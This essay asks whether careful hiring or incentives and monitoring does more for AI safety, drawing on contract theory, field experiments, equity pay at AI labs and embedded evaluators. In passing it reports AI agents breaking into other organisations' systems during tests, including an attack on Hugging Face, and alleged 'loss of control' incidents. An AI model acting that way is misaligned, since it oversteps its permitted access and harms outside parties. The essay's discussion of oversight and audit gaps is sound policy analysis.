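# Choosing the people who build AI or designing their incentives: which does more for safety

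## What selection and incentives mean for the people who build AI

An AI company can try to make its systems safer by choosing carefully who works on them, or by changing what its staff gain and lose from how they work. The first approach, selection, covers everything that determines who holds a job. The second uses incentives, which are rewards and penalties that depend on what a person does or on a measured result. Incentives usually need monitoring as well, since an employer has to observe conduct before it can reward or punish it. Every employer uses some of both, but people disagree about how much the motives and character of AI developers still matter once contracts, pay and monitoring are as effective as they can be. Much of the evidence comes from older occupations, including public services, auditing and banking.

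An imaginary case shows how selection and incentives relate. On the afternoon before a release, an engineer at an AI company reads the logs of a test that the new model has already passed. The test checks whether the model stops when a user tells it to. In four runs out of several hundred, the model stopped only after finishing a few more steps. The cause may be a fault in the test software or something that matters, and finding out would take two days. Nobody else has a reason to open those logs. Neither the engineer's contract nor the company's release checklist covers odd behavior in a test the model passed.

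### Hidden actions, hidden types and gaps in contracts

Economists describe employment as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. Here the company is the principal and the engineer is the agent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the work that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström the Nobel prize in economics, traces the basic difficulty to the fact that their interests conflict and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. A driver with full insurance, for example, may grow careless because the insurer pays for accidents and does not see the carelessness. Economists call this moral hazard, or hidden action.

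The engineer's conflict of interest is ordinary. A delay would annoy colleagues and use up a weekend, and if the four runs turn out to be harmless, the engineer will have nothing to show for it. Closing the log is a hidden action, meaning one the employer can't observe. According to Social Science Space, an employer with perfect monitoring could reward work and punish shirking, but such monitoring is often unrealistic.

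Moral hazard requires both conditions, however. In the academy's account, if there were no conflict of interest and employees always acted in the interest of both sides, the best contract would be a fixed salary, because an employer can usually bear risk more easily than an employee can. A related result is that the harder it is to observe effort, the less pay should depend on measured performance. The standard theory of incentives therefore leaves room for selection, at least in jobs where little of the effort can be observed, but it gives no method for finding people who would act in the interest of both sides.

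This is the problem of hidden type, and it arises before anyone signs a contract. Suppose two applicants have the same degrees and equally warm references, but only one would spend the two days on the logs. Each may have a fair idea of which they are, but the company has no idea. It therefore risks adverse selection, in which offering everyone the same terms attracts too many of the people the employer would least like to hire. Insurance is again the textbook example, because at a single price the people who know they are bad risks have the most reason to buy. Similarly, a job with high pay and light supervision may appeal most to people who intend to take advantage of the light supervision.

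Contracts for research are bound to be incomplete, meaning that they cannot specify what to do in every situation, because nobody can list in advance what a new kind of system will do. Hart and his collaborators argued in the 1980s that where a contract cannot specify what the parties should do, it must specify who decides. In the case of the four odd runs, that could be the engineer, a separate safety team, or the product manager whose launch is tomorrow. On the academy's account, allocating decision rights becomes an alternative to paying for performance. It also makes selection matter more, because whoever holds the right will be acting on judgement, without instructions.

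All of this takes the principal's aims as given. If the executives want the release more than they want to know about the four runs, an engineer who serves them perfectly will close the log without reporting them. Most of the people a dangerous system would harm are outside the company and have no contract with the engineer.

### Which jobs matter for safety

The engineer holds a safety-relevant role, meaning a job whose holder can make an AI system more or less dangerous. So do the researchers who design training methods, the evaluators who test models before release, the security officers who prevent theft and tampering, and the executives who set dates and budgets. Operators, who run a system after its release, also hold such roles, and may have to decide at three in the morning whether a report of misuse justifies switching something off.

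How power is divided among these people is debatable. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist, places much of it with technical staff. It argues that even fairly new hires can affect which features come first and how a company tests a model, and that they may be readier than their leaders to make sacrifices for their values. It also argues that AI laboratories cannot easily replace them, citing a technologist who told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That figure is hearsay, and the author admits it had already grown. The article is more convincing on the limits of this power. Perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, and leaders control the budgets for training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. When people resign in frustration, others take their places, often with similar ideas.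 A scrupulous evaluator can therefore guarantee a truthful report, but not that an executive will act on it.

### Caring, honesty and competence

Advice to hire "good people" usually conflates motive, character and competence. Motive is whether a person cares about safety. Character means traits, such as honesty and conscientiousness, that shape how a person acts across situations.

A researcher may care a great deal about safety and still be dishonest. She records the four odd runs as a software fault so that her company can release before a rival that she believes would do far more harm if it got ahead. She is also careless and has not checked whether the runs might really be a software fault. Her colleague is honest but indifferent to safety. He would answer truthfully if anyone asked about the logs, but nobody does, and he would not have known how to interpret them anyway. The person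 best able to interpret the four runs understands them at a glance but closes the file because his bonus depends on the release.

Employers do not always look for competence, motive and honesty together. OpenAI's job advertisements emphasise demonstrated ability, technical depth and "mission alignment", according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. That list covers competence and, roughly, motive, but not honesty, though a company might reasonably think that job advertisements are a poor way to screen for honesty.

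Intrinsic motivation is wanting to do a task for its own sake or for what it achieves, rather than for a separate reward. Prosocial motivation is the part of intrinsic motivation that comes from caring about the effect on other people. An engineer who loves puzzles might open the logs out of curiosity. That motivation is intrinsic but not prosocial, and it will fail when the important anomaly is dull. An engineer who cares about the eventual users has a reason to check the dull anomalies too.

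The same distinction applies to policies for the whole field. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises a 2017 paper by Seth Baum, contrasts extrinsic measures, such as regulations and financial incentives, with intrinsic ones, such as social norms among developers. Extrinsic measures generally rest on the premise that designers do not want to choose beneficial designs, so they need ways to check compliance and punish breaches. Intrinsic measures aim to make designers want beneficial designs. The two are connected, because developers' reactions to rules and rewards can determine whether an extrinsic measure works.

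### Who applies, who is hired, who stays

Selection begins with self-selection, in which people decide whether to apply for a job and whether to accept it based on the pay and the company's mission and reputation. The employer also screens applicants through interviews, tests, vetting or their past record. Who leaves matters as much as who joins. If a company hires a hundred careful people and the twenty most careful leave, those departures have selected against care even though the company rejected nobody.

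Pay and penalties, such as a bonus or a dismissal, are the most visible incentives. Promotion and status work more slowly and often have wider effects. Holmström showed that people on a fixed wage may work hard to convince the market of their quality, but VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* adds that such career concerns remove moral hazard completely only under special conditions. One condition is that the market can fully observe outcomes inside the firm, and it can't observe what is in a log that only one engineer opens. Status depends on a smaller audience, the engineer's colleagues. An engineer who catches a fault at the last minute has a reason to report it if colleagues admire people who do, and a reason to stay quiet if they groan, whatever the official policy.

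One measure can affect both selection and incentives. If a company raises its evaluators' pay, current evaluators may try harder, and different people may apply for the next vacancy. If testing is better a year later, the company can't tell from that alone which of these happened.

### How equity pay works

AI companies give employees much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or rights to acquire them. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fore reports. Some researchers probably receive far more than this average.

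Employees earn their equity grant over time, a process called vesting. Many companies add a cliff, an initial period that must pass before any of the grant vests. Anyone who leaves before the cliff ends gets no equity, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI Is Abandoning Vesting Cliffs in the Race for AI Talent* explains. Unvested equity is the part an employee loses by leaving before a set date.

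Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports an example from the stock-market prospectus of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In 2024 Anthropic granted its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, 14 million options, each a right to buy one share for $1.30. A quarter of them vested after one year, and the other 10.5 million vest over the following three years, at about 292,000 a month. At the end of 2025, about 8.2 million had not vested. The share price was then $17.66, which made each option worth $16.36, so leaving that day would have cost Rao roughly $134 million on paper.

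Anthropic also grants restricted stock units, which are promises of shares with no purchase price. Most of these require four years of service. They also required the registration of the share offering to take effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Until then, even an employee who had served four years did not own the shares. Holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. About $73 billion of that had vested, and the remaining $46 billion or so depended on people staying.

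Some people leave anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. He had been there for four months and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that his stock would have begun to vest after six months. He gave up all of it, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

A vesting cliff also makes it riskier for new employees to be unpopular. If the engineer with the odd test result is fired for holding up a release five months into the job, a six-month cliff means the engineer also loses the entire equity grant. OpenAI shortened its cliff from the customary twelve months to six in April 2025 and ended it that December. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the stated purpose was to let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received their first equity. Nusca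 attributes the change to competition for staff and does not mention safety, but it would also protect a new hire who raised an awkward question.

Vesting differs from a lock-up, which is an agreement not to sell shares for a fixed period after a listing. An employee under a lock-up owns the shares and would keep them on leaving, but cannot yet sell them. Anthropic has gone further than a lock-up. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that, after two early opportunities to sell, most Anthropic employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date of any sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must do so 60 days ahead. An engineer who discovers a serious fault therefore has little chance to sell before the news gets out.

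Ordinary equity therefore rewards employees for staying and for a rise in the company's value, but not separately for opening the log. A disaster might destroy the share price, so staff have some financial reason to prevent one. But Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and Holmström's work on teams showed that when many people share the proceeds of joint work, each is tempted to rely on the others' efforts. The incentive is therefore weak for each person. If a release is delayed, however, the engineer will hear about the consequences the next morning.

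### Three views and where they part

Advocates of incentives argue that people respond to rewards and penalties, so a company, or a government regulating it, should reward safe work and check that people do it. Advocates of careful hiring reply that too much of the work is invisible or impossible to specify, so safety depends on people who would check the logs without being asked. A third view is that organisation and competition matter more than either, since a company in a race will override careful staff and redesign inconvenient bonuses. Coxon said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

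The three views part on these points:

- Whether anyone can measure safe work well enough to reward it. If not, incentives may reward the appearance of safety.
- Whether high pay and a famous name attract people who care about safety, or bury them among applicants who want the money.
- Whether an employer can recognise trustworthy people at an interview, when applicants know which answers it hopes to hear.
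- Whether rewards, penalties and checks weaken the motives of people who would have done the right thing unpaid, an effect that economists call crowding out.
- Whether good motives survive years of deadlines, loyalty to colleagues and a growing block of shares.
- Whether the people whom a company has chosen and rewarded so carefully have the authority to stop anything.

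## The case for relying on incentives and monitoring

An employer can rely on incentives without knowing what its employees are like, as long as safe conduct benefits them more than unsafe conduct. Advocates of this approach doubt that an employer can judge character well enough to depend on it, and even excellent hiring leaves some mistakes. If Anthropic had judged 99% of its roughly 5,300 employees correctly, it would still have misjudged about 53, and one may be enough to steal a model or hide a failed test.

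People also change after a company hires them. An engineer who would have spent two days investigating four odd test runs at 26 may, at 30, manage a team that badly needs the release. The company does not interview her again, but a check strong enough to deter a selfish person still works on her, as well as on colleagues who had poor motives from the start. Outside regulators have no way to audit sincerity, but they can read a bonus plan or count how often a company repeats its tests.

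### Hume's maxim

The philosopher David Hume described the principle behind this approach in his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. Political writers, he reported, held as a maxim that anyone designing a government should assume that every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest, and should arrange matters so that this interest leads him to serve the public. Otherwise people would depend on the good will of their rulers, which they considered no security at all. The American founder Alexander Hamilton later took the maxim from Hume.

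Hume called the maxim just, but he did not believe that everyone was a knave. He found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and "false in fact", and he explained this by how people behave in groups. Honour restrains a person who acts alone, but a member of a party can count on its approval for anything that serves it, and soon learns to despise its opponents' complaints. A self-interested majority can also make a body that decides by majority vote act as if it had no honest members.

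Staff at an AI company rarely vote on releases the way a parliament votes on laws, but Hume's point about parties applies quite well to a company whose employees believe that they are the responsible ones and that a reckless rival is close behind. An engineer there can cut a corner and still feel honourable, because all their colleagues agree that the rival must not win.

Hume also saw a use for character. He asked why the House of Commons, which controlled the money, had not taken every other power as well. He answered that the Crown had offices to give away and many members wanted one, so their private interests held back the House. But he thought the Crown could rely on this influence only "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house", so even his best example of governing people through their interests depended on the character of some members.

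In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, apply similar reasoning to whole companies. They mostly assume that AI companies care only about profit. They don't find this plausible, but they treat it as a worst case because companies' other motives will rarely push against safety. They also warn that treating companies as profit-driven can be self-fulfilling, which resembles the worry about crowding out among individual employees.

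### When cheating pays

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler gave the maxim a more exact form in 1974. They were writing about police officers and other enforcers who might take bribes. In their account, a selfish person complies with a rule when

probability of detection × loss on detection > gain from breaking the rule.

An employer can deter misconduct by watching more closely or by giving people more to lose. Becker and Stigler suggested paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and giving them a pension that they would lose if dismissed for misconduct.

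Suppose an engineer could gain $200,000 by passing a model that should have failed, perhaps through a bonus for an early release. If the company found out, it would dismiss the engineer, who would lose $2 million in unvested equity. A selfish engineer would cheat if the company detects 5% of such cases, since the expected loss is $100,000, but would comply if it detects 15%, which raises the expected loss to $300,000. The decision changes at a detection rate of 10%. More equity can make up for weaker monitoring, since $6 million at 5% deters as much as $2 million at 15%. This suits AI companies, which already pay in shares and would find it hard to watch every experiment.

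But the deterrent shrinks as the shares vest. If the $2 million vests evenly over four years, the engineer has only $500,000 left to lose after three, and a 15% chance of detection now means an expected loss of $75,000. Cheating is profitable again, although neither the engineer nor the monitoring has changed. A pension avoids this problem because the sum at risk is still large at the end of a career.

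The calculation also assumes that the company punishes only the guilty. If the company sometimes mistakes an honest error for fraud, a careful evaluator risks $2 million every time she signs a report, and she may write down as little as possible.

Equity has a worse effect when safe conduct means reporting bad news. Suppose the engineer finds a serious fault in a model already on sale, and news of it would cut the share price by 20%. Reporting the fault would take $400,000 off the engineer's $2 million holding, even if the company welcomed the report. Staying silent is risky only if someone might later discover that the engineer knew. If that chance is 15% and the penalty is the whole holding, silence costs $300,000 on average, $100,000 less than reporting the fault.

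A larger grant does not help, because it raises the cost of reporting and the cost of silence in the same proportion. A selfish engineer with a holding of any size stays quiet until the chance of detection exceeds 20%. The example leaves out the possibility that the fault comes to light anyway, which would make reporting less costly by comparison. The example also matters less when the engineer reports a fault privately before release, since the company may fix it without affecting the share price.

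### Cameras in Indian schools

Becker and Stigler offered a theory, but experiments have tested whether closer monitoring and different pay change behavior. *Incentives Work*, a 2012 paper by Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan, describes one in rural Rajasthan, where a charity ran small one-teacher schools and many teachers were often absent.

A lottery assigned about half of 113 schools to the new scheme. In those schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, using a camera with a date and time stamp that the teacher could not alter. Teachers earned 500 to 1,300 rupees a month, depending on how many days of attendance the photographs confirmed. Teachers in the other schools received a flat 1,000 rupees a month, and the charity reminded them that it could dismiss them for poor attendance.

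On unannounced visits, 42% of teachers were absent in the ordinary schools and 21% in the schools with cameras. Pupils' test scores in the camera schools rose by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the others, a modest but useful gain. Pay seems to have mattered as well as the camera. Some teachers missed so many days in a month that coming in once more would not have raised their pay, and their attendance jumped when a new month began and attendance could raise their pay again.

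The charity achieved this without looking for more conscientious teachers. But attendance is unusually easy to measure with a photograph, which couldn't prove that an engineer thought hard about a test.

### Auditors in Gujarat

A second experiment comes closer to the work of an AI evaluator. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories had to get a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they chose and paid themselves. An auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client. Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement, and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*.

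The study covered 473 factories over two years. Half of them, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so a factory could not pick a lenient auditor or withhold payment. A separate team returned to some factories without warning to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to that team's.

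Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The improvement also appeared when the researchers compared the same auditing firms' work under both systems. A firm could report truthfully on one factory and falsely on another in the same season, depending on who assigned the firm and who checked its work. This is strong evidence for relying on incentives, because reporting improved without a change of people.

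The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The factories also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could impose costly penalties, including closure. An honest audit of an AI model might change much less if it went only to the company that built the model.

### The White House accord

The best-known commitment to outside checking in AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document and notes that the president spoke of corporate "self-policing".

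The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, describes them as follows:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
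- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports.

In principle, these layers should raise the chance of detection. A manager who ignored the four odd runs would escape notice only if the internal team and the outside evaluator both missed them and nobody told the board. But the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but there is good reason to share her concern, since the factories in Gujarat also had outside auditors.

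The signatories face no legal penalty for breaking the accord. Askell and colleagues argue that liability law, market forces and regulation, which usually push companies to make safe products, may be too weak for AI, partly because customers cannot judge how safe a complex system is. Liability may now matter more. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges some 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If courts made such incidents expensive, executives would have a stronger reason to want accurate audits.

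### What embedded evaluators can see

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside an AI company and examines how it trains and tests its models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

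The investigation of that attack shows how hard it is for outsiders to examine enough of the evidence. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a third researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

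On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors for its first embedded pilots. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised them "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report odd test results in confidence would therefore have reason to hesitate. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

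A dispute at OpenAI may add to that caution. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, evaluators learn less when employees are afraid to talk to them.

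Access affects what evaluators discover, but the public also needs to hear what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

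### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A harsh report could therefore put Accenture's other business with Anthropic at risk, as well as its evaluation fee. Accenture's staff may be entirely honest, but like Gujarat's auditors, they work for a client who can replace them. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant commercial business at a lab should serve as its embedded evaluator.

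Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. That would remove the fee as a source of pressure, but the amount of checking would then depend on what donors are willing to fund. METR worked on similar terms in its earlier evaluations, accepting free access and computing credits from AI companies but no payment.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar behavior in its models. Transluce, a nonprofit, will take no payment, but OpenAI will cover computing costs, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and will decide whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only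 internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

Transluce declined a fee but still depends on OpenAI for access. It hopes to return for a larger assessment in early 2027, which OpenAI could refuse to allow. Transluce has tried to limit the pressure this creates by promising to report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That makes refusing more embarrassing for OpenAI but doesn't prevent it.

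Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but a company that helps to repair a system is poorly placed to audit it.

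Under a closer copy of the Gujarat system, every AI company would pay into a common fund, an outside body would choose the evaluators, and a second team would repeat some of their tests. Anthropic and OpenAI now choose their own evaluators, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the resulting balance of power as lopsided. It also reports that researchers doubt test results show much about how a model behaves in the real world, which independent funding would not solve.

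### Awards for whistleblowers and pay that companies can recover

An award for reporting could offset the $400,000 that the engineer would lose by revealing a fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, already pays people whose information leads to sanctions above $1 million between 10% and 30% of the money collected. In 2025 two US senators proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer a similar reward for reporting illegal exports of AI chips.

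These schemes cover only particular offences, so the engineer might qualify for an award if the company had lied to investors about the fault, but not if the model was merely dangerous. At the minimum rate of 10%, a penalty of $4 million would just cover the engineer's $400,000. If the engineer thought the case had a one in ten chance of succeeding, the penalty would have to be $40 million for the expected award to be as large. These figures don't include the risk of dismissal, which legal protection addresses separately.

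Deferred pay and clawback instead make concealment more expensive. Deferral means paying part of someone's earnings years later, as AI companies already do through vesting. Clawback means recovering pay already received. In the earlier example, the engineer had only $500,000 of unvested equity after three years. If the company could also recover the $1.5 million that had vested, the full $2 million would again be at risk, so a 15% chance of detection would again deter cheating.

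American clawback rules concern accounting. A listed company that corrects its accounts must recover bonuses that its executives would not have earned on the corrected figures, whether or not they did anything wrong. Hiding a failed safety test does not trigger this duty. Investors may soon learn less about clawbacks and the risks created by how companies pay their staff. According to National Law Review's *Securities and Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026), the SEC proposed in November 2026 to remove the clawback check boxes from the front of annual reports and to stop requiring companies to disclose those risks. The proposal covers listed companies in general and is open for comment until January 2027.

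An AI company could write its own clawback terms for safety, but it would need to recover pay only from people who concealed a serious fault. If it took back pay whenever a serious fault came to light, everyone who knew of one would have another reason to hide it. Deferred cash would also work better than deferred shares, although it is harder for a young company to afford. An engineer with $2 million in deferred cash and no shares would lose no money by reporting a fault, even if the share price fell. Staying silent, with a 15% chance of detection, would cost the engineer $300,000 on average.

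## The case for relying on who is hired

If an employer detects only 15% of misconduct, a large penalty can make up for the low detection rate, but it deters only people who think someone might catch them. An engineer who wants to know whether the model is safe will examine the four odd runs even if she is certain that nobody will check. Tena-Sánchez (2011) argues in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance* that almost every situation offers some chance to break a rule unseen, and that people who comply only for a reward or from fear of punishment will take it.

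Advocates of careful hiring conclude that an employer should spend more on finding people who want the right result and less on watching them. This can work even if most applicants aren't trustworthy, as long as the employer can find enough who are.

### People who already want what the employer wants

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, made this argument about elected politicians and extended it to principals and agents generally. Under what she calls the sanctions model, voters presume that a representative's interests conflict with theirs, so they watch her and threaten to remove her. Under the selection model, they look for a candidate who already wants what they want and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, so they can spend relatively little effort monitoring her once she is elected.

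The two models differ in when the principal spends its money. Mansbridge argues that spending on choosing the agent beforehand is more efficient the likelier it is that principal and agent share the same aims. Suppose a company could vet an evaluator thoroughly for $50,000, or hire her quickly and pay someone $20,000 a year to repeat her tests. If she stays for five years, vetting costs half as much. But if the company picks the wrong person and nobody repeats her tests, the mistake may go uncorrected for all five years.

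Mansbridge thinks selection is efficient when agents face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. Work on a new AI model fits these conditions well. Nobody predicted the four odd runs, nobody else was going to open the log, and the right response depended on what the engineer found there.

Mansbridge's requirements for the agent are harder to meet. Voters can check the public voting record of a legislator who seeks re-election, but an employer can learn little from an evaluator's published papers about how she handled an awkward test result at her last job. Mansbridge also wants the agent and principal to agree on specific policies as well as overall direction, which is difficult in a field where people who all want safe AI disagree about what that requires.

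Even well-chosen agents should account for their work. Mansbridge pairs selection with narrative accountability, in which agents explain what they did, and deliberative accountability, in which they discuss it with the people they serve. The engineer might write down what she found in the four runs and why it justified a two-day delay, and her colleagues could then challenge her reasoning. A scheme that only penalized late releases would discourage her from examining the runs in the first place.

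In the journal version of the article, Mansbridge (2009) argues that the two motivations are always mixed. An engineer who cares about users also wants to keep her job and her shares, so the practical question is how much to put into each approach. Mansbridge believes political scientists have neglected selection. In the early 1960s they treated it as one of two ways for constituents to control a representative. After the 1970s they focused mainly on the other, the sanctions model, although data seemed to show that selection often predicted behavior better. Those data concern politicians, however, and an AI company usually knows much less about an applicant than voters know about a sitting legislator.

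### Screens first, sanctions second

The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed an order in which to use the two approaches. His chapter *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996) argues that the economists' theory of rational choice, read sympathetically, supports a more nuanced approach to regulation than its critics assume. As Tena-Sánchez summarises his work, Pettit objects to designing institutions for Hume's knaves because a sanction strong enough for the most selfish person is far stronger than most people need. Pettit thinks people are generally willing to comply but also corruptible.

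An institution should therefore begin with screens, which determine who takes part and what options they have. In a trial, for example, each side can reject a juror who may have an interest in the outcome. The court then does not have to monitor or threaten him, and rejecting him does not imply that he would have behaved badly. The institution should then choose sanctions that an ordinary, willing person would not find insulting, and keep severe ones for people who repeatedly break the rules.

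Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, whose work Pettit drew on, described the sanctions as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom by trying to persuade a business to comply, and moves up a level only after exhausting the options below. At the top, it can take away the business's licence.

The jury example is useful for AI companies because this kind of screen requires no judgement of character. Just by reading its bonus plans, a company could identify anyone whose bonus depends on a release date and bar them from deciding whether the model has passed its tests. Equity makes this harder. If nearly everyone at the company owns its shares, excluding everyone with a financial interest in the release would leave almost nobody inside to decide. The company would have to use outsiders or pay its evaluators differently.

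Pettit also recommends screens that add options, such as a way for people to complain or for a court to get expert advice. For example, the engineer might have the right to take the four runs directly to the board's safety committee. That would help a conscientious engineer whose manager wants the log closed, but it wouldn't make an indifferent one open it.

Screening comes first partly because sanctions can affect who takes part. Tena-Sánchez warns that very severe penalties may discourage virtuous people from entering a field, while very high rewards may attract villains. An evaluator who could lose $2 million over an honest mistake might reasonably prefer to work elsewhere.

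### A model of workers who care

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), the economists Besley and Ghatak worked out how much an employer gains from hiring people who share its mission, such as doctors committed to saving lives or researchers who want to advance knowledge.

In their model, a worker chooses how much effort *e*, between 0 and 1, to put into a project, and *e* is also the project's chance of success. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by *e*²/2, so each equal increase in effort lowers it by more than the last. The employer cannot see effort, only whether the project succeeded, and pays a bonus *b* if it did. Apart from any pay, success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker. For an engineer investigating the four runs, θ measures how much she wants to find the true cause.

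Leaving aside the fixed wage, the worker's expected gain is

*e*(*b* + θ) − *e*²/2.

A little more effort raises the first term at the rate *b* + θ and the cost at the rate *e*, so the worker does best by choosing *e* = *b* + θ. Caring about the result raises effort exactly as much as a bonus of the same size, but the employer does not have to pay for it.

The employer's expected gain is what it keeps from a success multiplied by the chance of success, or (π − *b*)(*b* + θ). A larger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer with less of its value. The best compromise is

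*b* = (π − θ)/2.

Suppose success is worth 0.8 to the employer. If the worker does not care about the project (θ = 0), the best bonus and the effort are both 0.4. If θ = 0.4, the best bonus falls to 0.2 but effort rises to 0.6, so the employer pays half the bonus and the project is 50% more likely to succeed. If the worker cares at least as much as the employer does, the best bonus is zero.

These results hold when the worker has no attractive alternative. If a rival makes a good offer, the employer has to match its value to the worker through pay or the satisfaction of the work. Suppose the rival's offer is worth 0.245 more to either worker than the fixed wage alone. At the worker's best level of effort, *e*, the job is worth *e*²/2 more than that wage, so the employer must raise the bonus until effort reaches 0.7.

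| | Worker who does not care (θ = 0) | Worker who cares (θ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus without a rival offer | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Effort without a rival offer | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Employer's expected gain, before the fixed wage | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Bonus with a rival offer | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Effort with a rival offer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Employer's expected gain, before the fixed wage | 0.07 | 0.35 |

With the rival offer, both workers make the same effort, but the one who cares accepts a bonus that is smaller by 0.4, the value of θ. The rival offer more than halves the employer's gain from the indifferent worker and barely changes its gain from the one who cares. But even the worker who cares gets a larger bonus than before.

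In the model, a larger bonus raises any given worker's effort, but an employer whose workers care can get more effort while paying smaller bonuses. Comparing organisations could therefore give the false impression that bonuses reduce effort. Besley and Ghatak use the model to explain why nonprofit hospitals rely less on performance bonuses for their managers than commercial hospitals do.

### What the model assumes

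Besley and Ghatak assume that the employer can see perfectly which workers care, which removes the most difficult part of hiring. They also assume that motivation is fixed, so a bonus cannot weaken it, and that workers have no wealth, so they cannot pay a fine for failure. Because the model treats all workers as equally able, it cannot help an employer choose between a brilliant engineer who is indifferent to safety and a mediocre one who is careful.

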